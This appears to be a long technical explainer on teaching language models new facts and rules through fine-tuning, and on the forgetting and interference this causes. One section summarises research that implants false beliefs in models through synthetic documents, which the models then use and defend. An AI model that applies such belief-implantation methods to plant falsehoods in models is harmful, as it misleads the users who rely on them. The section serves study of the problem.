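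From the warranty announcement, EntiGraph might produce one text about purchase dates and repairs and another about cordless vacuums and consumer protection. Each would state the three-year term from a different starting point. Together, the texts would provide the variety that Allen-Zhu and Li found necessary and the reverse direction that a single statement lacks. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models answered more questions without the source as the amount of synthetic text grew. Simple paraphrasing helped less, and adding retrieval improved the results further.

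The model that writes the synthetic documents may fill gaps in the source with guesses. Asked to relate "battery" to "warranty", it may state that the warranty covers the battery when the announcement doesn't mention it. A person can check fifty question-answer pairs in an hour, but checking thousands of synthetic documents takes much longer.

### Prompt distillation

A model that can't recall a fact will often answer correctly when it has the document in its prompt. Prompt distillation trains the model without the document to give the answers it would give with it. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, did this in four steps:

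1. The model reads a document and writes varied questions about it.
2. With the document still in its prompt, the model writes an answer to each question.
3. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, reads the document, the question and the answer. At each position in the answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. Another copy, called the student, reads only the question and the answer. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter so that the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

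The loss at each position is a sum over all tokens:

loss = Σ p_teacher × log (p_teacher / p_student)

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose that after "The warranty lasts" the teacher gives 0.90 to "three", 0.09 to "36" (as in 36 months) and 0.01 to "two", while the student gives them 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. The loss is 1.36. As training reduces the loss, "three" and "36" become more probable and "two" becomes much less probable. SFT on an answer containing "three" would start from a loss of 1.61 and keep raising the probability of "three" towards 1, as if "36" were just as wrong as "two". Kujanpää and colleagues also flatten both sets of probabilities during training, so that tokens the teacher considers unlikely have more effect on the loss.

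They tested the method on four collections of about 200 documents each, drawn from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews, with 1,000 test questions per collection. These are the averages over the four collections for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training and no documents | 35.6% |
| Continued pretraining on the documents | 46.5% |
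| SFT on questions and answers | 80.7% |
| Prompt distillation | 88.4% |
| Retrieval without training | 89.2% |
| Prompt distillation with retrieval | 90.0% |

The largest improvement in the table comes from training on questions and answers instead of documents. This explains much of the difference between Ovadia and colleagues' poor results and Mecklenburg and colleagues' fairly good ones. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the model trained on documents was given less text, but training longer on the documents led to overfitting and didn't help.

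Distillation then closes most of the remaining gap to retrieval. SFT needed about ten times as many training questions to match what distillation achieved with 20 per test question. With 200 training questions per test question and some other changes, distillation reached an average of 90.5%, slightly above retrieval alone.

These scores required about 150 training questions per document, or 30 per test question, and the main run on each collection took a day on one GPU. The LoRA matrices had a rank of 1,024, and lower ranks gave lower accuracy. The developer also needs access to the model's probabilities for all tokens, which many commercial services don't provide. The training questions were written without access to the test questions but from the same documents, so the scores mostly measure recall.

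Using a larger teacher mostly didn't help the 8-billion-parameter Llama or a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Kujanpää and colleagues suspect that the student then learns the larger model's style instead of the facts, which is plausible because SFT weights every token of an answer alike. *MixSD* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by building each training answer token by token from the model's own predictions. The model makes some of these predictions with the right answer in the prompt, so the new fact appears in wording the model was already likely to use.

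Kujanpää and colleagues also tested whether models could combine the facts they had learned. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs, whereas each of their training questions concerned a single paragraph. Llama answered 53.0% correctly before training, 68.9% after SFT, 73.7% after distillation and 79.5% with retrieval. The trained models could evidently combine facts learned separately. But distillation, which had nearly matched retrieval on simple questions, was about six points behind it on HotpotQA, which suggests that facts in the weights are harder to combine than the same facts in the prompt.

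### Whether models act on what they have learned

The most thorough tests of whether models use the facts they are taught rely on deliberately false ones. If a model is taught that cakes bake at 450 °F and then sets a smart oven to that temperature, it probably didn't learn the number in pretraining, where the usual figure is 350 °F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B.

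The researchers' main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which is related to EntiGraph. They gave a language model a description of a world in which the false fact was true, and it wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, one fact at a time. For comparison, they also tried putting the fact in a persuasive prompt and using AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one association with another.

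Some tests never mentioned the fact. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Both the document-trained and the prompted models generally answered as if the false fact were true, though less often when the fact was absurd. AlphaEdit did badly, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

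The prompted models often abandoned the false fact when the researchers told them to reason from first principles or had another model argue against it over four turns. The document-trained models usually kept it and defended it. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, mentioned that 350 °F was common advice but still answered 450 °F. Making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

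Fine-tuning can teach a model facts that it uses and defends, although Zhao and colleagues' models reasoned poorly with the facts they learned. Slocum and colleagues used far more training text, tens of thousands of documents for a single fact. Variety also mattered, as training on diverse documents carried over to other tasks better than training on paraphrases of the description. Neither study shows that ten question-answer pairs about a warranty would be enough.

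The prompted models' weakness is also less serious than it looks, because the facts were false, and a model that drops a false claim when told to think carefully is behaving well. A model has less reason to reject a true warranty term from the company's own records. Later work found the same ordering, however. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. When a user asked whether it was sure and then claimed that authoritative sources disagreed, the trained model held on to the fact more often than the original model, but less often than models trained on documents about that one fact.

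Sutradhar and Roger also found that the single-fact training made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. The models' scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed, so a company that relied on those benchmarks to check for damage would have missed this problem.

### Replacing an old fact

To replace a fact rather than add one, SFT has to make the new answer more probable than the one the model already gives. If a model hasn't learned the warranty's length and gives four possible terms equal probability, "three" has a probability of 0.25 and an SFT loss of 1.39. If the model has learned "two" so firmly that "three" has a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61. Unlike DPO, SFT has no rejected answer to make less probable directly. It makes "two" less probable only by making "three" more probable, and only in contexts similar enough to the training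 examples.

How hard this is depends on how well established the old fact is. Slocum and colleagues sorted their false facts accordingly:

| Kind of fact | Example | What it has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No contrary text |
| Before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports to the contrary |
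| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics |

Document training was most fragile on egregiously false facts. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify the error when researchers asked what was wrong with a text that stated the law. Training had not removed the old fact, and the model used it when the question changed.

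The researchers also trained classifiers on the internal activations of a smaller Llama model to separate implanted false facts from true ones. The classifiers missed all the false facts set after the training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then, but detected most of the others. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because a classifier can also pick up stylistic quirks of synthetic documents. Still, the pattern fits the behavioural results, since implanted facts looked more like ordinary knowledge when they contradicted less of what the model already knew.

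On this scale, the vacuum's two-year warranty should be fairly easy to replace. A few product pages and reviews probably mentioned it, so it is closer to the golfer than to gravity. Romeo's name, which Kadous and Hakhamaneshi tried to change to Bob, is near the gravity end. New facts can be hard to teach for a different reason. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events from after the training data ended, the trained models still declined to answer 20% of the time on the grounds that the events were too recent, compared with 50% for the untrained model.

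Unlike the old facts in these examples, the old warranty term isn't false. Vacuums bought before 2024 had a two-year warranty, and customers will keep asking about them. Slocum and colleagues wanted to remove the old belief, and by one measure they succeeded, since classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements usually rated the original fact as false afterwards. For the appliance maker that would be a new error, so its training data should give the date along with the term and include pairs of questions that differ only in when the customer bought the vacuum. The data should also cover products whose warranty hasn't changed, or the model may apply the three-year term to everything the company sells.

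### Telling recitation from use

Someone who hasn't seen the training data should write the test questions, and at least some should call for a different kind of task, not just a different wording. Because the training examples above include working out when a warranty ends, another question of that type would test little more than arithmetic with new dates. These would be more informative:

| Test | Example | Right response |
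|---|---|---|
| New wording | What guarantee comes with a cordless vacuum if I order one today? | Three years |
| Applying the fact | I bought my cordless vacuum in March 2024 and it failed in September 2026. Is it under warranty? | Yes, after 30 months it is still covered |
| The old fact | I bought mine in November 2023 and it failed in September 2026. Is it under warranty? | No, its two-year warranty has ended |
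| A task that needs the fact | Write a short product description for our cordless vacuum and mention the warranty. | The text says three years |
| A neighbouring fact | How long is the warranty on your corded vacuum? | Whatever it was before training |
| Challenge | The shop says it's only two years. Are you sure? | The assistant keeps to three years and explains the January 2024 cut-off |

The developer should ask the model these questions before and after training, and also ask the untrained model with the announcement in its prompt. If the trained model passes only the test of new wording, it has learned to recite the term. If it fails to apply the fact but the untrained model succeeds with the announcement, the model can do the reasoning, but training hasn't made the fact usable enough. More varied examples may help, or the company can use retrieval. If both fail, the problem is the model's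 reasoning.

A guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so the test should include several purchase dates on each side of the cut-off. An assistant that tells every customer their vacuum is covered will answer the March 2024 question correctly but get the November 2023 one wrong.

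## What new facts do to the facts a model already had

Suppose the assistant now gives the new cordless warranty correctly in every test. It may also have started to give the wrong filter size for an older vacuum, which it used to get right, even though the fine-tuning didn't cover filters. Many facts depend on the same weights, so training that adds one fact can damage others. Researchers often call these errors hallucinations, a word that elsewhere covers any fluent but false statement but here means a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

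### Slow learning, then rising errors

Gekhman and colleagues devised their grades of knowledge, from HighlyKnown to Unknown, to study this problem. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on question sets of equal size in which the share of Unknown facts ranged from none to all. They trained for up to 50 passes through the data, by which time the model had memorised every training answer. The test questions were not in the training data but covered the same 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is.

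The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. It then fell as the model learned the rest. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

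If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about four percentage points. In that setting, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% at the end. Training only on Unknown facts lowered accuracy far more. Even on HighlyKnown test questions, it fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues also removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. This made almost no difference if they stopped training when accuracy peaked, but helped considerably if they trained to the end. The harm therefore came from learning the Unknown facts, not just from training on fewer known ones. It also spread to seven kinds of fact that the training data didn't cover, so learning where unfamiliar places are could cause errors about who founded a company.

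These results came from one model that gave short answers. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, mainly Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested it on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. In the first pass or two, the model learned the question format and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. By the end of training, it had learned 94.6% of the new facts, but its held-out accuracy had dropped to 78.0%. When they trained it on the known questions alone, held-out accuracy ended at 95.8%.

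In two models with seven to eight billion parameters, held-out accuracy ended at 85–86% after training that included new facts, compared with 95–97% after training on known facts alone. Accuracy fell more on less securely known facts. In the small model, accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell from about 64% to 43%, so a test of only HighlyKnown facts would understate the damage.

### Guessing, capacity or interference

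John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave one explanation in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. The people who write training answers don't know which facts a model has. If an answer contains a fact the model lacks, SFT trains the model to state it without any basis. The model may learn to guess, including on other questions.

Another possibility is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. A third is interference, in which learning about one thing alters what the model has stored about similar things. Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as Bergadena, which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question wording and the countries were the same for both.

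After the model learned a million facts about places with name-like labels, its accuracy on held-out facts dropped by 39 points. A million facts about places labelled with random identifiers lowered it by at most four points, although the model learned all the new facts in both cases. Neither learned guessing nor limited capacity seems to explain this difference. Learned guessing should do similar harm in both cases, because the model knew equally little about both kinds of place. Limited capacity should also do similar harm in both, and more as the number of facts grows.

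The researchers then made some names partly random and taught the model 10,000 facts of each type. They measured how closely the untrained model's internal representations of the invented places resembled those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Drop in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
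| Name-like, with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, which finds an answer by matching the internal representation of a subject. In a simplified version, a training step on a new fact also shifts the scores for an old subject, in proportion to the similarity of the two subjects:

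change for the old subject = change for the new subject × similarity

If a training step raises the score of "Greece" by 1 for Bergadena, and Bergadena's similarity to Milan is 0.7, the step also raises the score of "Greece" by 0.7 for Milan. At a similarity of 0.1, the rise would be only 0.1. The model gets Milan's country wrong once another answer scores higher than "Italy". This can happen sooner if "Italy" started with only a small lead, which would explain why MaybeKnown facts are more vulnerable.

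The equation predicts the order of the four rows but not the size of the effects. The similarity for random identifiers was 0.45, which is not negligible, yet a million of them did less damage than 10,000 name-like places.

The experiment is strong evidence against limited capacity and a general habit of guessing. It doesn't rule out that the model could learn a narrower habit of guessing about anything that sounds like a town, which training on random identifiers would not teach. Interference still looks more likely, because the model's internal representations of held-out places shifted about twice as far after training on name-like places as after training on identifiers.

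### When every fact of one kind is new

Similar wording can also spread the damage. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a model the facts about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining, and kept half of those people for testing. The model did not see the other 1,000 until fine-tuning.

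The model's accuracy on an attribute of known people, such as their university, fell by more than half when all the fine-tuning questions about that attribute concerned new people. Accuracy on the other attributes fell less. When the training set also included some questions about known people's universities, accuracy fell slowly at first as the share of new facts rose. Without those questions, even a small number of new facts lowered accuracy severely. This gives the appliance maker another reason to include questions about warranties that haven't changed.

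Dang and colleagues also trained models on reasoning tasks about new people and tested them on altered versions of those tasks about known people. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on versions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on versions with the same meaning but different wording. Kaplan and colleagues had kept the wording fixed and varied the names. Together, these results suggest that errors can spread through similar wording or similar names.

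Dang and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. After training on new facts, models gave less weight to the person's name in a question and more to the rest of the question. A simple remedy, KnownPatch, puts some known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy on known people came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data worked less well. A developer who tries this should check that the model still recalls the new facts after the final stage.

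### Penalising drift from an earlier copy

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself:

1. Train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format.
2. Freeze a copy of the model as the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and new facts together, with an added penalty for giving different token probabilities from the teacher's.

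loss = SFT loss + λ × drift penalty

The drift penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which prompt distillation also uses. But this teacher has no document in its prompt and can't supply the new facts, so it only keeps the student's predictions close to what they were. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Kaplan and colleagues used 1.

A model can learn a new fact while staying close to a teacher that doesn't know it. Suppose the teacher gives "two" a probability of 0.95 for the length of the warranty, and gives the new answer, "three", 0.05. With Kaplan and colleagues' settings, the loss on this one token is lowest when "three" has a probability of about 0.63, whereas SFT alone would keep pushing it towards 1. At 0.63, the greedy answer would be "three", but sampled answers could still be "two" fairly often. Developers should therefore test the model with the settings customers will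 use.

On the small Qwen model, self-distillation reduced the loss of held-out accuracy from about 15 points to 2, with little effect on how many new facts the model learned:

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
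| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that seem most important for known facts. Like LoRA, it restricts how the weights change. Self-distillation instead restricts how the predictions change, which appears to be more effective because even a small change to the weights can alter an answer.

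A teacher copied from the model before any fine-tuning hadn't learned the question format and slowed learning, while one copied later had already lost some old facts. The penalty worked about as well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but not when it covered 76 random ones.

### Keeping new facts out

Fine-tuning data often contains facts that nobody means to teach. A developer who wants to change a model's tone may use sample answers full of names and dates the model does not know. In that case, the simplest remedy is to remove the examples that contain unknown facts.

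Gekhman and colleagues tried replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were Unknown and training stopped at the model's best point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of all the questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong without the replacement. The replacement also kept longer training from lowering the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

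Selective freezing restricts which weights can change, without changing the training data. These models contain attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the small model learned the question format and kept nearly all its old facts, but learned just 1% of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers gave almost the same results as standard SFT.

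Training all the attention layers didn't protect old facts well enough in the seven- and eight-billion-parameter models, so the researchers had to train only one of the several weight matrices in each attention layer. Developers who freeze some of a model's weights should measure how many new facts it learns, since the same choice of layers may not work in another model.

Training only on well-known facts did harm too, lowering the small model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from about 16% to 5%. Gekhman and colleagues had likewise found it useful to include some MaybeKnown examples.

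### Ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning sets are not lists of obscure facts. To test more typical data, Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They used another language model to find facts in the data, turned these into questions, and kept 1,000 questions for testing. The model knew 229 of the answers well before training. The researchers also measured how often another model preferred its answers to reference answers on 200 instructions:

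| Training method | Preferred answers after four passes | Highest held-out accuracy across all runs | Held-out accuracy after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.9% | 86.0% |

The pattern matches the earlier experiments, but the evidence is weaker. Standard SFT lost 7.4 points, or about 17 questions, from the highest score, but only 2.6 points, or six questions, from the score before training. The smaller loss could easily be chance. The differences in preferred answers are also small, given that the same untrained model's score varied by up to two points between runs. The results suggest that ordinary instruction data can damage a model's knowledge of facts it already had and that both remedies help, but they don't show that the damage is usually large.

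### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning, which uses on-policy data, seems to cause less forgetting than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and using software tools. When models trained by the two methods did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their ability on six unrelated benchmarks.

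The researchers found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's output probabilities on the new task. They explored this with a small network that had to classify pictures of digits as even or odd. If the picture showed a 4, the network could answer with any even digit. Reinforcement learning strengthened whichever right answers the network already favoured, whereas SFT trained it on answers that might be far from those. When the researchers calculated which right answers required the least change and used those for SFT, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

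Their chemistry experiment supports the same conclusion. Sampling answers from the model and training only on the correct ones caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. SimPO, a preference-training method related to DPO, caused about as much forgetting as SFT when its chosen and rejected answers came from outside the model. Switching from SFT to preference training may therefore not protect old knowledge unless the answers come from the model being trained.

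Drift is an imperfect measure of forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task and 71% in the language models. Lambert gives only the higher figure. *Retaining by Doing*, a 2025 study of on-policy data, found a correlation of 0.52 between drift and forgetting, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation.

On-policy training also has an obvious difficulty with missing facts. If a model answers "two years" in all 170 samples, reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get round this by showing the teacher the answer:

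1. The model being trained, the student, sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. A copy of the model, the teacher, sees the question and a correct example, and gives token probabilities at each position in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Even if the student writes "two", the teacher will probably favour "three" at that point, so training raises the probability of "three". Prompt distillation is similar, except that the model writes the training answers with the document in its prompt.

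The researchers used this method to teach a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model facts about natural disasters in 2025. The model then got every detail right in 89% of its answers, compared with 80% after SFT and 91% when it had the right article in its prompt. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% after training with this method and 80% after SFT.

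However, the forgetting results that Shenfeld and colleagues report in detail come from training on skills, and they are average scores on general benchmarks, not tests of individual facts. Their method took about four times as long as SFT and did worse than SFT on a three-billion-parameter model, which was poor at learning from examples in its prompt. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that this method has no separate control over how closely the student follows the teacher. Kaplan and colleagues' method has such a control, λ.

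### Checking held-out facts and deciding when to stop

Testing a model only on the new material won't reveal damage to its knowledge of old facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 2023 model Llama 2 7B on questions and answers about a software library. On test questions, 18% of its answers were wrong and another 38% were right but contained unnecessary details. These are useful measures of how well the model learned the library, but the study didn't track facts it had known beforehand.

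Before training, a developer should collect several hundred questions that the model already answers correctly and keep them out of the training data. Some should resemble the new facts in subject, names or wording, because those are most at risk. For the appliance maker, these questions could cover corded vacuums, other products' warranties and models with similar names. Others should be unrelated, to show how far any damage spreads. Including some MaybeKnown questions will give earlier warning, although their scores will be noisier.

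The developer should save a copy of the model after each pass through the data and test each copy on both new and held-out facts. A parallel run on known facts alone helps separate the effect of the new facts from that of fine-tuning in general. Scores for overall answer quality can't replace these tests. In the Alpaca experiment, the researchers used such a score to choose the copy from the fourth pass, by which time standard SFT had reduced held-out accuracy from 86.9% to 80.3%.

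When to stop training depends on its purpose. A developer teaching a new format or tone can stop once the model has learned it, before accuracy on held-out facts falls. If the aim is to add facts, stopping then would probably leave most of them unlearned. The developer should set two limits in advance, such as at least 95% accuracy on the new facts and a drop of at most two points on the old ones, and keep the first checkpoint that meets both. If none does, training for longer is unlikely to help, and the next step is to add known facts to the training data or use self-distillation.

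## Why copying good examples is a weak way to enforce a rule

With varied questions and some protection for older knowledge, SFT can teach the assistant the new warranty term. The assistant also breaks two rules by exceeding the word limit and sometimes telling customers to open a sealed battery pack. The company could use SFT for these faults too, by collecting several hundred good answers and training the model to reproduce them. That worked for tone in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. There are mathematical reasons to expect it to work less well for rules, but only measuring how often the model complies can show how large the difference is.

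### What a good example shows

A fact is an easy target for SFT because the training examples contain the one right answer, such as "three years" for "How long is the warranty?" The model needs a wider range of examples to learn to use the fact, as the warranty questions showed, but many of those examples still include "three years".

A prohibition covers every answer the assistant might write, and a good answer obeys it by leaving something out. Suppose the company's style guide also forbids exclamation marks. A training set of 25 good answers, each 20 sentences long, has 500 sentences and no exclamation marks. But a writer who used one exclamation mark per 500 sentences on average would produce a set with none about 37% of the time, so the set barely distinguishes a strict rule from a mild dislike. The set probably also contains no Latin and no mention of Belgium, and nothing in it shows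 which of these omissions the rule requires. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) make a related point about summaries in *RLHF Deciphered*, which is that SFT trains a model to imitate good summaries without defining what makes them good.

The battery rule is even harder to show by example, because few questions give the assistant a chance to break it. A thousand good answers about deliveries would follow the rule but teach the model almost nothing about it. Even a good answer to a question about a battery, such as an offer to send a new one, doesn't show that opening the old one would have been dangerous and not just unnecessary.

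The argument applies to prohibitions and to rules that seldom come into play, but not to all rules. If every answer must end with a case number, every example contains one, and SFT directly raises the probability of what the rule requires. Tone is similar, since most sentences in a friendly answer are friendly.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a rule bans exclamation marks, but each sentence has a 2% chance of ending in one. The chance that a 20-sentence answer contains none is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about 33% of answers break the rule. If training reduces the chance per sentence to 0.2%, only about 3.9% of answers do.

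That is a large improvement for the company, but it barely lowers the SFT loss. In a clean example, avoiding the mark contributes only −log 0.98, or 0.0202, to the loss for each sentence.

| Chance per sentence | Answers that break the rule | Loss from avoiding the mark, per clean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 0.404 nats |
| 0.2% | 3.9% | 0.040 nats |
| 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.004 nats |

Going from the first row to the second lowers the loss by 0.36 nats per answer. For a 400-token answer with an average loss of 0.5 nats per token, that is a reduction of less than 0.2% from a total of 200 nats. Slightly better predictions of ordinary words could lower the loss just as much without preventing any violations. A developer who watches only the loss could easily miss the difference between a model that breaks the rule in a third of its answers and one that breaks it in one in 25.

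The calculation assumes that sentences are independent, but violations probably cluster, because one exclamation mark makes another more likely. At the same average rate, fewer answers would then break the rule, but those that did would break it more times.

### How hard each method pushes

A small change in the loss could still come from a strong push on the right token, so it is worth calculating the push itself. At each position, the model computes a score z for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

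p(token) = e^z(token) / sum of e^z over all tokens

The SFT loss is −log p for the token in the example. Differentiating it with respect to the scores gives the direction in which training moves them:

- The score of the example's token rises in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability.
- The score of every other token falls in proportion to its own p.

Suppose a rule bans exclamation marks, and a training example that follows it ends a sentence with a full stop. If the exclamation mark had a probability of 0.02 at that point, the example pushes its score down by 0.02 units. At a probability of 0.002, the push is only 0.002 units, so it fades as violations become rare. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that the fine-tuning loss suppresses wrong tokens only implicitly, because the probabilities have to add up to one.

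In a simplified case where the full stop and the exclamation mark are the only options and training adjusts their scores directly, cutting the probability of the unwanted mark from 2% to 0.2% takes roughly ten times as many steps as cutting it from 20% to 2%. The next tenfold reduction takes ten times as many again. Real models share weights between positions, and their training software rescales the steps, so the example indicates the trend but doesn't predict exact step counts.

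In preference training, a rejected answer can contain the exclamation mark. DPO lowers the probability of that answer, which pushes the mark's score down in proportion to 1 − p, so the push stays near its full strength when p is small. DPO also multiplies the pushes from both answers by a common factor, which *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) separates out in its analysis:

factor = beta × (1 − σ(beta × margin))

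With a beta of 0.1, the factor is 0.05 at the start of training, when the margin is zero.

| Probability of the exclamation mark | Push from a clean SFT example | Push from a rejected answer | The same push after DPO's factor of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.049 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.050 |

These figures show only how each method's push depends on p, not which method is faster overall. A beta of 0.5 would make the last column five times larger, and developers often use a lower learning rate for DPO than for SFT. With the settings in the table, SFT pushes harder than DPO when the mark is common.

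The push from a preference pair also fades, but it does so as the margin between the two answers grows. If beta times the margin reaches 1, the factor falls from 0.05 to 0.027. The margin reflects every difference between the answers, so if the chosen one is also shorter and warmer, training may widen the margin through those qualities and do little about the exclamation mark. A pair that is identical up to the mark avoids this. At that position, the combined pushes from the two answers raise the score of the full stop, lower that of the exclamation mark by the same amount, and cancel for every other token.

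Preference training also requires rejected answers that contain the mark. When the chance per sentence is 0.2%, only 3.9% of randomly sampled answers contain it, so the average push from random samples shrinks as this chance falls, much as it does in SFT. Preference training has the advantage only if the developer looks for violations, for instance by sampling thousands of answers and keeping those that a program flags, or creates them by adding the mark to clean answers.

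SFT's weak push makes it inefficient but also helps keep it safe, because a push that doesn't fade can damage the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) examines a simple form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones from a fixed collection. Its objective doesn't limit how far the probability of bad answers can fall, and without safeguards the model eventually degenerates. Removing the bad answers turns the method into SFT, which is stable but learns nothing from them. DPO's factor offers some protection, although DPO can still lower the probability of the chosen answer along with that of the rejected one. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), pushing down an already improbable answer also shifts probability from other answers to the model's most probable one.

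### Single tokens and whole answers

The 120-word limit applies to the whole answer, so Lambert's contrast between training on tokens and training on whole responses matters here. SFT on 110-word answers trains the model to predict each next token, including the marker that ends the answer, but the training data contains no example of what to do at word 121. A preference pair can compare a 110-word answer with a 150-word one, and a verifiable reward can be based on the word count.

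DPO has a milder version of this problem. *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that DPO weights all tokens of a rejected answer equally, whether or not they caused the rejection. If 99 of an answer's 100 tokens are harmless, DPO lowers their probability too, except where the chosen answer contains the same text and the opposing updates cancel. GAW-PO instead gives each token in the rejected answer its own weight.

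### Training on text the model did not write

SFT examples usually come from people or other models, so the text before each token is already good. In use, the model continues its own text, including its mistakes. If the assistant has mistakenly written "To check the cells, first remove the", it should stop and correct itself, but clean examples don't include that situation.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, tested the value of training on a model's own mistakes. Their models tended to repeat themselves, sometimes writing the same word dozens of times. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty to the usual loss for each unwanted token:

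penalty = −alpha × log(1 − p(unwanted token))

Alpha sets the strength of the penalty. If alpha is 1, an unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.02 adds only 0.02.

The researchers applied this penalty in two ways. One penalised words that had already appeared earlier in human-written training text. The other had the model write a continuation and penalised the phrases it repeated there. They then measured how many four-word sequences in greedy continuations were repeats:

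| Training | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2% |
| Penalty on human-written text | 28.3% |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% |
| Both | 5.8% |
| Human writing | 0.6% |

The penalty on the model's own text took only 1,500 updates and helped more than the one on human text. It also seems to have done little harm, as the models predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

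However, the penalty doesn't stop the push against an unwanted token from shrinking as the token becomes rare. Welleck and colleagues show that it changes the push from p, the token's probability, to (1 + alpha) × p. Repetition was common in these models, so reducing it is little evidence that the penalty can remove the last few violations of a rule. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) found that the version of the penalty applied to human text can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens.

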